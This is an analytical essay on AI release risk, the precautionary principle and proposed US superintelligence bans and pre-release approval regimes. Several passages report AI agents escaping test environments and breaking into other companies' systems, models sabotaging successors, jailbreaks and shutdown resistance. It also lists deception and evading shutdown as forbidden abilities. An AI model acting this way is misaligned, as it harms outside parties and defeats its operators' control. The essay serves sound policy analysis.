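# Risk analysis and precaution before the release of advanced AI

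## The decision to release a powerful AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The frontier models of 2026 write software, answer expert questions in the sciences and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Releasing such a model means making it available outside the company that built it, to selected users, to the public, or as files that anyone can download. The same model can help a hospital find security flaws in its network and help criminals exploit them. Companies, governments and researchers therefore disagree about what a developer should have to know and demonstrate before release, and about who should judge the evidence.

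A developer can release a model in steps rather than all at once. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted (people use the model through a site or app that the company runs), cloud-based or API access (other software sends requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, uses a similar seven-step scale. A developer can stop at any level, and the risks change from one level to the next.

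### From training to downloadable weights

Suppose a company is training a model that will turn out to be very good at finding unknown flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. The company also has the model practise as an agent, running programs and using tools over many steps without a person approving each one. The model can therefore harm outsiders during training if it gets past the limits of its test environment and into somebody else's computers, as happened in several incidents of 2026. Stopping the run and deleting the weights would not undo a break-in at another firm. In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary practices for this stage. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they advise developers to carry out a structured risk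 assessment before a training run begins. The idea predates the incidents. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) cites a survey of 51 experts in which 94% at least somewhat agreed that companies should assess risks before training, and 98% that they should do so before deployment.

Next the company's own staff start using the model, partly to test it and partly to get work done. This internal use lasts weeks or months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months. Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, internally from 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. During internal use, the model may misbehave on its own initiative, or an employee may misuse it, perhaps in a version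 without the usual safety filters. Either could lead to sabotaged research, a catastrophic attack on people outside the company, or theft of the model's weights.

A developer can easily withdraw a model from its staff, but sabotage is harder to reverse, because a model that helps to train its successors could pass the damage on to them before anyone noticed. A stolen copy cannot be recovered. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 primer on internal deployment, described its governance as apparently absent. Delaney and colleagues count three legal frameworks that now touch on it, but outsiders still see little of what happens inside companies.

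The company then gives a short list of partners access to the model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners and did not plan to offer it generally, because it believed wide access would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in June 2026 at the US government's request, as Reuters reported in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. The people at risk now include anyone whose systems a careless or dishonest partner might attack. The company can close a partner's account, and because the list is short, it has some chance of tracing who did what.

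General release opens the model to anyone with an account. The company still runs it on its own machines, so it can watch for abuse, refuse requests and ship a fix to every user at once. Some users will get around the refusals. Dawn's *OpenAI to unveil GPT-5.6 on Thursday after delaying launch* reports Anthropic's warning that making any model fully robust to such "jailbreaks" is "probably impossible". The company can also withdraw the model. Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users after a government order of 12 June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using them, and the government lifted its curbs less than three weeks later. Withdrawal prevents further use, but an attacker who has already had the model write a working exploit can still use that exploit.

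The last option is to make the model's weights downloadable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can open a closed model later, but that nobody can reverse an open release. Open weights have considerable benefits. Researchers can inspect the model, a clinic can run it without sending patient data to another company, and speakers of small languages can adapt it to their needs. But the same access lets a malicious user retrain the model to remove its safeguards and share the result. Hosting sites can take copies down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a real barrier for casual users but a weak one for determined users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore calls for research on testing for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, before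 the weights are released.

It is less settled how much opening a model's weights adds to the risk. The largest open models need a lot of computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of them to come mainly from well-resourced groups. They also see no substantial evidence that opening the weights makes loss of control more likely. Their framework is partly the work of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models and so may have an interest in these conclusions. A thief can also take a model from any earlier stage straight to this one, without the preparation that a planned release allows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025.

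### Hazard, capability and risk

People often misunderstand each other in this debate because they use one word for capabilities, hazards and risks. A capability is something a model can do, and how well it can do it under given conditions. For example, our imagined model can find and exploit unknown software flaws. A hazard is an event or activity that could cause harm, such as an extortion gang using the model against hospitals. Describing a risk also requires numbers, or at least judgements of size. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk by the probability of harm and its severity.

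A test score is evidence about a model's capability. To estimate risk, an analyst also has to know who has access to the model, what safeguards are in place and how well the potential victims can cope. Tse and colleagues group these factors into the deployment environment, the source of the threat, the capability itself and the resilience of society. For example, publishing a model's weights online may not change how well it can hack hospitals, but it greatly changes the risk.

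Risk analysis, in the broad sense that matters for release, is the work of finding the ways a system could cause harm and estimating how likely and how severe each one is, and how uncertain the estimates are. (The standards are fussier. They call the whole assessment "risk assessment" and keep "risk analysis" for the estimating in the middle.) In outline, and with invented numbers, it goes like this:

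1. Find the hazards. One of them is the attack on hospitals.
2. Describe scenarios. A gang obtains access, gets around the refusals, finds a flaw in widely used hospital software and shuts down the hospitals of a whole region.
3. Estimate likelihood and severity. Analysts put the chance at 1 in 1,000 per year if only vetted partners have the model and 1 in 50 if anyone can download it, with the same number of deaths either way.
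4. Compare the result with a risk tolerance, the level of risk, fixed before the analysis, above which the activity may not go ahead. Say it is 1 in 500 for an event of this severity.
5. Decide. The company may serve its partners and may not publish the weights, unless it finds a safeguard that brings the second number down.

The risk tolerance has to be set before the risk is estimated, or the people making the estimate can adjust the tolerance to fit the result. Some companies state their tolerance in terms of marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that small additions can accumulate into a large one, although this approach seems reasonable for any single release.

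The estimates in step 3 are also the weak point. If the narrowest range the evidence supports for vetted partners is 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100, the tolerance falls inside that range, and the comparison can't show whether the risk is acceptable.

### Controllability

Some of the risk comes from what a system might do regardless of its users' intentions. Controllability is people's ability to direct, correct, restrict and shut down a system, even when it would otherwise act differently. Direction means that the system pursues the task its operators set, within the limits they intended. Correction means that they can change its behaviour when they find it wrong, by retraining it or giving it new instructions, and that the change lasts. Restriction means limiting which files and networks the system can access and whose money it can spend. Shutdown means halting the system and being sure that no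 copy is still running.

Operators may have some of these abilities without the others. They can easily restrict and switch off a chatbot with no access to tools, even if it follows directions badly. An agent that follows directions well in every test may still be hard to stop when it disobeys, if it has wide permissions and works faster than anyone can read its logs. The words "including when it would act otherwise" matter because obedience in testing is evidence that operators can direct a model, but little evidence that they can shut it down. As the National Law Review describes the US agencies' practices of October 2026, developers should build controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses, and should watch in particular for an agent copying model weights or running a model where nobody monitors it. Either could leave a model running after the operators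 believe they have shut it down.

The same agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Operators may still be able to end such an incident. Loss of control is worse because the system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer restrict or shut down other people's copies, and each person who downloads the model can control it only as well as they know how.

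### Two errors and the burden of proof

Whoever decides on release can err by releasing a dangerous model or withholding a safe one. Withholding a safe model also harms people, but this is easy to overlook because they are hard to identify. When OpenAI held back GPT-5.6, it complained that this kind of process would keep the model from developers, businesses and cybersecurity professionals who could benefit, and some of those professionals protect hospitals.

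A developer can err by releasing a dangerous model or by withholding a safe one, and could choose between these risks by comparing expected losses if the relevant values were known. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, D the loss from releasing it if it is dangerous, and B the benefit lost by withholding it if it is safe. Release has the lower expected loss when pD is smaller than (1 − p)B, or equivalently when p is below B/(B + D). If D is 999 times B, the threshold is 1 in 1,000. But there is no agreed value for p, and D and B are also open to dispute.

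The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and it determines what happens when the evidence does not settle whether a model is safe. The developer must withhold the model if it has to show safety, but can release it if the regulator has to show danger. For example, a red team, a group of testers playing the attacker, might spend a month on the model and find nothing alarming. If the regulator bears the burden, the release goes ahead. If the developer bears it, the developer still has work to do because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions, a failure to find risks does not mean that they are low.

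Releasing a model too early is also harder to reverse than withholding it too long. A company can release a withheld model later, but it cannot recall weights it has published, so Tse and colleagues want developers of open models to set their warning levels more conservatively. Delay can also cause permanent harm, for example if a hospital is attacked in the meantime through a flaw that the withheld model would have found. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks useless or unnecessary rules and waiting risks serious harm.

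### Who decides in December 2026

The developer mostly decides whether to release a powerful AI model, under a safety framework that it wrote itself. The framework is typically a set of commitments to add safeguards once a model reaches a given level of capability. The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice add duties to assess and reduce risk. Laws in California and New York require developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it, but Delaney and colleagues note that they set no minimum standard for the plan. US federal arrangements are formally voluntary. Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for government access for up to 30 days before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners, and it expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. But Axios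 reported, citing one unnamed source, that the Commerce Department had approved the broad launch of GPT-5.6, and *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), a critical commentary, describes a process driven by government pressure without published criteria. The federal testing centre has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

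Few people defend this as a finished system, and four positions compete to replace or preserve parts of it. Some people would forbid superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, until its developers have shown that people can control it. Others want a public authority to examine and approve each powerful model before release. A bill described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* would give the National Security Agency a similar role. A third group would let developers release a model when they judge it ready, but would give government the power to halt it. A business leaders' group called for such a power in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Opponents of precautionary limits reject the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting against serious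 possible harm before science has settled whether it will occur, and want government to step in only on evidence of actual danger.

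## The case for forbidding superintelligence until it is shown to be controllable

People who want to forbid superintelligence usually admit that nobody knows how likely it is to end in disaster, and they consider this ignorance a reason to stop. The argument is older than AI. Governments have long had to make decisions about pesticides, fisheries and industrial chemicals before scientists agreed on the dangers. The rules that diplomats, lawyers and philosophers proposed for such cases make up the precautionary principle. These rules differ greatly in strength, and a government could ban superintelligence temporarily, permanently or not at all depending on which one it adopts.

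### Four versions of the precautionary principle

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, a state may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. It may still object that a measure costs too much.

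The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners drew up at a conference centre in Wisconsin in 1998, is much stronger. It calls for precaution against any threat of harm to health or the environment, and it leaves out the condition that the measures be cost-effective. It also puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity, so whoever wants to spray a pesticide has to show that it is safe. Finally, it requires decision-makers to give the people who might be affected a part in the decision and to examine all the alternatives, including not going ahead.

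Neither text explains why this much caution is rational. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to explain it in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), using a rule from decision theory called maximin: compare the options by their worst outcomes and choose the one whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule for living this is absurd. A follower of maximin would never cross the road to buy bread, because the worst outcome of crossing is death and the worst outcome of staying at home is a day without bread. Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, most of which he takes from the philosopher John Rawls:

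- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they cannot accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic, so a merely imaginable horror does not count.

Crossing the road fails the test, since we know roughly how rarely people die on the way to the baker.

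The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the principle's most prominent critic, but he defends a narrow version of it for catastrophes. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argues that regulators should give special attention to catastrophic risks even when they can't say how probable the worst case is, and that it can be worth paying to keep an option open when the alternative can't be undone. Unlike Gardiner, he wants regulators to keep counting the precaution's costs and the new risks it creates.

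### Building now, later or never

The four versions imply different policies on superintelligence. Suppose a controlled superintelligence is worth 100 if people build it now and 80 if they build it after a delay. Carrying on without one is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −10,000. These numbers are invented, and only their order and rough proportions matter.

| Option | If control is already good enough | If control needs years more research | If control is impossible |
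|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | Benefits soon (100) | Catastrophe (−10,000) | Catastrophe (−10,000) |
| Build after control is shown | Benefits later (80) | Benefits later (80) | No superintelligence (0) |
| Never build | No superintelligence (0) | No superintelligence (0) | No superintelligence (0) |

Principle 15, if extended from the environment to AI, rebuts only the argument that developers may build now because nobody has proved the danger. It does not favor any one of these options. A government that took the threat seriously would still have to ask whether waiting is cost-effective, which is much of what people disagree about.

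Under the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle, the developer bears the burden of proof and may build superintelligence once it has shown that the system can be controlled. If control turns out to be impossible, no developer will ever meet that burden, and the ban will be permanent without anyone having decided that it should be.

Maximin rules out building now, which has a worst outcome of −10,000, but it does not rank waiting against never building, because the worst outcome of each is 0. Waiting does better than never building in two of the columns and no worse in the third, so if the table is right, there seems to be little reason to prefer never building. Sunstein's version also favours waiting, as long as the loss from delay is small enough to accept. Waiting loses at most 20 and leaves both options open, whereas a permanent ban gives up 80 in two of the columns.

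Comparing building now with waiting also lowers the risk a person should accept for the benefits. If the only alternative to building now were never building, the gamble would have a positive expected value as long as the chance of catastrophe was below 100/10,100, or about 1 in 100. If control is instead certain to come with more research, building now gains only the difference between early and late benefits, so the chance of catastrophe has to be below 20/10,100, or about 1 in 500. A temporary ban would then give up only what is lost through delay, though advocates of speed often count everything superintelligence might bring as lost.

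However, the table leaves out the possibility that developers are wrong when they show control. Suppose a system that has passed the demonstration still has some chance e of escaping control. Waiting then has an expected value of 80(1 − e) − 10,000e, which is better than never building only if e is below 1 in 126. Under maximin, any such chance gives waiting the same worst outcome as building now, so never building is the best choice, however good the evidence of control is.

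Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic could allow the ban to end. If the demonstration of control is strong enough, a later loss of control is no longer a realistic outcome and can be left out of the comparison. "Shown to be controllable" would then mean that the evidence is good enough for sensible people to stop planning for failure. Whether anyone can produce such evidence for a system cleverer than its examiners is an open question, and the choice between a temporary and a permanent ban depends largely on the answer.

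### Risking everyone's life

Several advocates of a ban describe building superintelligence as a gamble that nobody has a right to take. Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy argued in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023) that companies should have to prove their systems safe before deployment, rather than leaving the public to prove them dangerous. Unlike a player of Russian roulette, a company building superintelligence does not know the odds and endangers other people. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, has also argued that people will never be able to fully control a superintelligence, so in his view a ban that lasts until control is shown would be permanent in practice.

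An OpenAI researcher, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, put the maximin argument more simply. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), he said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". People who expect larger benefits than he does will answer that the decision should also take those benefits into account.

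Gardiner's conditions help show where that disagreement lies. Few people would call human extinction acceptable, and there are no reliable probabilities, although experts offer many estimates. It is harder to establish that extinction is a realistic outcome, and harder still to establish that people should care little about the gains.

To show that the danger is realistic, advocates rely on what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). Gorillas survive at the discretion of a more intelligent species, and humans could end up in the same position. In Russell's account, a machine with a badly specified goal would have reason to resist being switched off, even if it didn't hate us, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) sets out three premises: people can build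 a machine vastly better than humans at the kinds of thinking that matter for taking over the world, they may do so fairly soon, and unless they make sure that its goals match theirs, it may pursue other goals at their expense. Häggström regards the timing as the premise most open to reasonable debate. Critics also dispute the step from different goals to catastrophe. But the danger is more than imaginable, because the argument describes a mechanism and some present-day systems already misbehave in ways that fit it.

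The condition about gains is hardest to meet under a permanent ban. Someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal about what superintelligence could do for her. Under a temporary ban she gives up less, though perhaps still her life. Gardiner's principle therefore supports a temporary ban better than a permanent one, and a short delay better than a long one.

Häggström, a mathematical statistician, makes the most detailed moral case. He imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal as the bridge is starting to lift and asks the passengers whether to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was about to decide whether to release GPT-5. The cases differ in three ways, each of which Häggström thinks makes Altman's duty of restraint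 greater. The driver knew the risk, while nobody has a reliable estimate for a new model. Altman's decision put eight billion lives at stake rather than a few, and the benefit was a very useful product rather than five minutes saved. Finally, the driver asked the passengers, while Altman was not asking the people he would put at risk.

A risk can be unwise to take even if no disaster follows, so humanity's survival since OpenAI released GPT-5, the day after the date on Häggström's paper, does not refute him. His own example is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and judged it very unlikely, but they ended their report by recommending further work on the question. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge of the test did not know this. Häggström finds the same pattern in OpenAI's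 report on GPT-4, in which the company described the model as "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and called for more research.

He does not ask for zero risk. If GPT-5 had one chance in 10³⁰ of ending civilization, he wouldn't object, since crossing the street probably carries a greater risk of setting off a global catastrophe by some freak chain of events. One chance in a million is a harder case. Multiplied by eight billion people, it gives an expected 8,000 deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses", for a single product. But he hesitates to rest the case on that multiplication. Decision theorists have long disagreed about tiny probabilities of enormous losses, and the same arithmetic can justify almost anything if the loss is large enough.

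Häggström combines the Wingspread burden of proof with a risk tolerance. He discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who calls the greatest extinction risk a person would accept from AI development their "Faust parameter" and sets his own at 2%. Häggström gives no figure for himself, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He concedes that others may contest that judgement, but argues that developers should have to show before deployment that the risk is small.

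He also warns against applying the Faust parameter to one model at a time. If every release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. This calculation shouldn't be taken as a forecast, because the risks of successive models are probably not independent, and most of the danger may lie with the first system capable of taking over. But his point about limits is sound, because a society willing to accept a total risk of 2% has to divide that risk among every model from every company, and no company can do that alone.

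Consent is the least settled part of the argument. In medicine, informed consent means that a patient can refuse. If each of eight billion people could refuse a new technology, no significant one would be introduced. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that if people can't refuse, we should not call it informed consent. Häggström accepts the difficulty and asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. This is more workable, though a majority in one country would still be accepting a risk for everyone else. Häggström's reasoning also applies to any release whose risk the developer has not shown to be small, so anyone who accepts it has as much reason to want official approval of each powerful model as to want a ban on superintelligence.

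### The objection that precaution forbids every option

Sunstein's main objection to the strong precautionary principle, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that it gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market because it hasn't been proven safe protects patients from its side effects but leaves their disease untreated. If any unproven threat to health is enough to forbid an action, the principle forbids both selling the drug and banning it. Sunstein argues that people overlook this by considering only the risks that frighten them.

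The objection applies to superintelligence with some force. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts the deaths that will occur during a delay among its harms. Aaronson accepted a 2% risk of extinction because he thought that plenty of other things threaten humanity and that AI might save us from them. So a ban might lead to catastrophe too, if it left people unable to stop, say, an engineered plague.

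In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher of science Daniel Steel replies that a usable version of the principle has to specify how bad the harm must be, how much evidence of it is needed, and what precaution to take. The version must also be consistent, meaning that it must not forbid its own precaution when the same standards of harm and evidence are applied to it. If several precautions pass this test, decision-makers should prefer the least costly one, a requirement Steel calls efficiency. Consistency and efficiency together make up his account of proportionality, the idea that a precaution should fit the threat.

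If the standard is "any plausible harm to health", a ban on superintelligence fails the consistency test, because a delay in curing diseases is also a plausible harm to health. Sunstein is right about that version. If the standard is "human extinction by a mechanism for which there is some scientific evidence", the principle forbids building a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control, but allows a temporary ban unless someone can describe a comparable mechanism by which the delay would kill everyone. Aaronson hints at such mechanisms in his reply, but they depend on superintelligence arriving in time to save us and being controllable when it does, which makes them too speculative to support his argument. The principle can therefore give clear guidance if it is reserved for the worst harms. A ban on superintelligence is then more efficient than a ban on all AI, and a temporary ban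 is more efficient than a permanent one if it protects people equally well.

Irreversibility already makes releasing a model too early worse than releasing it too late. It matters even more when the possible loss is extinction, because nobody would be left to reconsider. Sunstein's own argument for keeping options open therefore counts against his position here. But a long ban could also close options, by letting expertise disappear or driving research into places where no one can inspect it.

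The consistency test is harder to pass when only one country imposes the ban. The table assumed that a single decision-maker chooses for the world. If the United States stops and a less careful developer elsewhere continues, an American ban may cause the disaster it was meant to prevent, and the same version of the principle would then forbid the ban. President Trump made the competitive point in September when he said "whoever wins superintelligence wins," as quoted in Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Häggström answers that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be keener than American ones to destroy the world. That is plausible, but Chinese leaders may estimate the risk differently or trust their own engineers more. The case for precaution is therefore strongest for an international ban that countries can verify. For a ban in one country, the case depends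 on how far ahead that country is and what its rivals would do.

### A ban with an exit and a ban without one

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the Superintelligence Statement in October 2025. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing it until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a separate bill, reproduces both conditions among its findings.

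This is close to the middle row of the table, with Häggström's collective consent added. Russell, who also signed, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. He is right about the logic, because a developer that could satisfy the scientists and the public could go ahead.

The Statement would need much more detail to work as a law. It does not name a body to decide when a consensus exists, or say how much dissent a consensus allows. Scientists might agree about one design and one laboratory and still doubt the next. Public buy-in could mean a referendum, an act of parliament or a run of favourable polls. Since both conditions have to hold, the public could refuse a system that every scientist considered safe. This makes sense if people are also entitled to object to the economic and political upheaval that even a perfectly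 obedient superintelligence would cause.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas went further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

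Their reasons are more political than Gardiner's, but their argument has a similar structure. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a 3 September press release from his office, Sanders argues that company leaders admit they do not fully understand the technology and that it is escaping their control, so it is irresponsible to let them make it more powerful. The release cites cases in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other companies' systems. It also quotes earlier promises by the three companies to stop or delay development if they could not make it safe, and presents the bill as a way to hold them to those promises. Casar told reporters, according to Roll Call, that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry".

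The incidents show only that developers can't yet reliably control the systems they have, while a permanent ban justified by loss of control would require evidence that nobody could ever control a superintelligence. The sponsors could also argue that no person or company should have that much power, even if they can control it. Casar alludes to this when he warns of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans". But the sponsors rely mainly on the control argument, which better supports the Statement's temporary prohibition.

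The bill would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI. The ban has no end date and no test that a developer could pass, so even a developer with excellent evidence of control would have to persuade Congress to change the law. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. After that, the Los Angeles Times reports, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment.

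The pause ends when a regulator has rules, whether or not anyone has learned how to control the systems it covers. That may be reasonable, since the department would then examine models individually. But a department under a sympathetic president could staff itself quickly, publish weak rules and end the pause without any improvement in safety. An underfunded department might remain short of staff for years, prolonging the pause for reasons unrelated to risk. The small budget of the present federal testing centre makes that second outcome a realistic concern.

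Under the bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Chinese-language report on the bill, explains this as losing the right to operate, forced dissolution and confiscation of assets. Employees who do not make the decisions could be barred from the industry for ten years. Because the penalties are so severe, developers need to know in advance which systems the law forbids.

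### Whether existing models would be covered

The sponsors described the forbidden systems in different ways during September. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accompanied the announcement on 3 September. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", including systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

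The sponsors described superintelligence more narrowly when they introduced the bill on 23 September. In their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, it is AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", or that can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Matching humans is no longer enough, and this version omits "undermining" and the phrase about easy modification. The Standard's account of the House bill matches this version. The new wording matters a great deal for existing models, though it may not be a change of policy, since the sponsors' other press release of 3 September already spoke of systems that "surpass" human intelligence.

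OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement. Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI at about the human level. If Brockman is right, Astra matches people across a broad range of tasks and would be illegal under the one-page summary. Under the later wording, a prosecutor would have to show that it exceeds human performance in most domains, and much would depend on which humans the court compared it with. A model can do better than the average adult in most subjects and still do worse than the best specialist in nearly all of them. The Superintelligence Statement avoids this problem by requiring that the system significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, which is well beyond what Brockman claimed for Astra.

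But a model can fall under the Sanders–Casar ban without being superintelligent, because the bill also prohibits systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. HK01 adds evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives a similar list that includes the ability to speed up AI research. It presents the list as the bill's definition of superintelligence, whereas the other two accounts keep the list separate from that definition.

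Some existing models almost certainly have several of these abilities. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to complete an assignment. AI systems already help write the software for their successors. An ordinary chatbot can write a convincing lie if asked, and the flaw-finding model from our earlier example could carry out an unauthorized attack. Read literally, a ban on these abilities would therefore cover most of the frontier models now in use, even though Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and that he hopes for medical breakthroughs.

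The sponsors sensibly include precursors, because a developer may learn only after training how capable a model is, and a law that applied only to finished superintelligence would often come too late. An earlier threshold gives people time to stop, but it works best if crossing it triggers an examination. A permanent ban on any system with a common and useful skill does poorly by Steel's standard of efficiency. The bill also offers some less drastic remedies. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, it could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable. Existing models might therefore survive in a reduced form, if their developers could remove the forbidden abilities without ruining the models.

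The pause in the House bill would affect existing models. It generally applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that the head of the department would adjust each year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about twice that amount to train GPT-4, released in 2023. By late 2026 the threshold covers many models besides the most capable ones. During the pause, nobody could train, fine-tune (train further on a narrower task) or otherwise modify a covered system, or deploy one that had not yet been released.

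Models already on the market could apparently stay there as long as developers did not modify them. Developers often correct a model by retraining it, so this rule, read literally, would stop them from repairing a dangerous fault that users discovered during the pause. Legislators could solve this with an exception for safety fixes, although they would have to stop companies from passing off improvements as repairs.

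Even some groups that worry about superintelligence have not supported the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, said that the sponsors deserved credit for taking the matter seriously but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Casar reported that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such agreements and to use export controls against development abroad, but the domestic pause would not depend on reaching an agreement. If other countries refused, the United States would lose the benefits of further development and might be no safer.

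Both bills were still in committee in late 2026, and they lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors in the House, wants a pause and a ban to top the party's agenda from the first day of the new Congress. President Trump could veto such legislation. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the Sanders–Casar bill, reportedly plans a bill of his own. According to Crowell & Moring, it would forbid models capable of recursive self-improvement until a set of federal guardrails was in place.

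## The case for government approval before each release

A company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new drug in the United States. Supporters of pre-release approval want a similar rule for frontier models. The developer would submit evidence that its model is safe and controllable, and could not release it until a public authority agreed. Such a rule doesn't depend on a definition of superintelligence, and a developer with good evidence could go ahead without waiting for Congress to repeal a ban.

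*Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper by Akash Wasil and colleagues, proposes that regulators list the categories of catastrophic risk and set a limit for each. Developers would then have to show that their activities keep the risk below those limits. Failing to find a danger would not be enough. The paper's illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for widespread loss of control and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society has not prepared for. They do not specify whether each limit applies to a year, a model or the whole industry. A law would have to specify this because, as Häggström warned, the risks of successive releases can add up.

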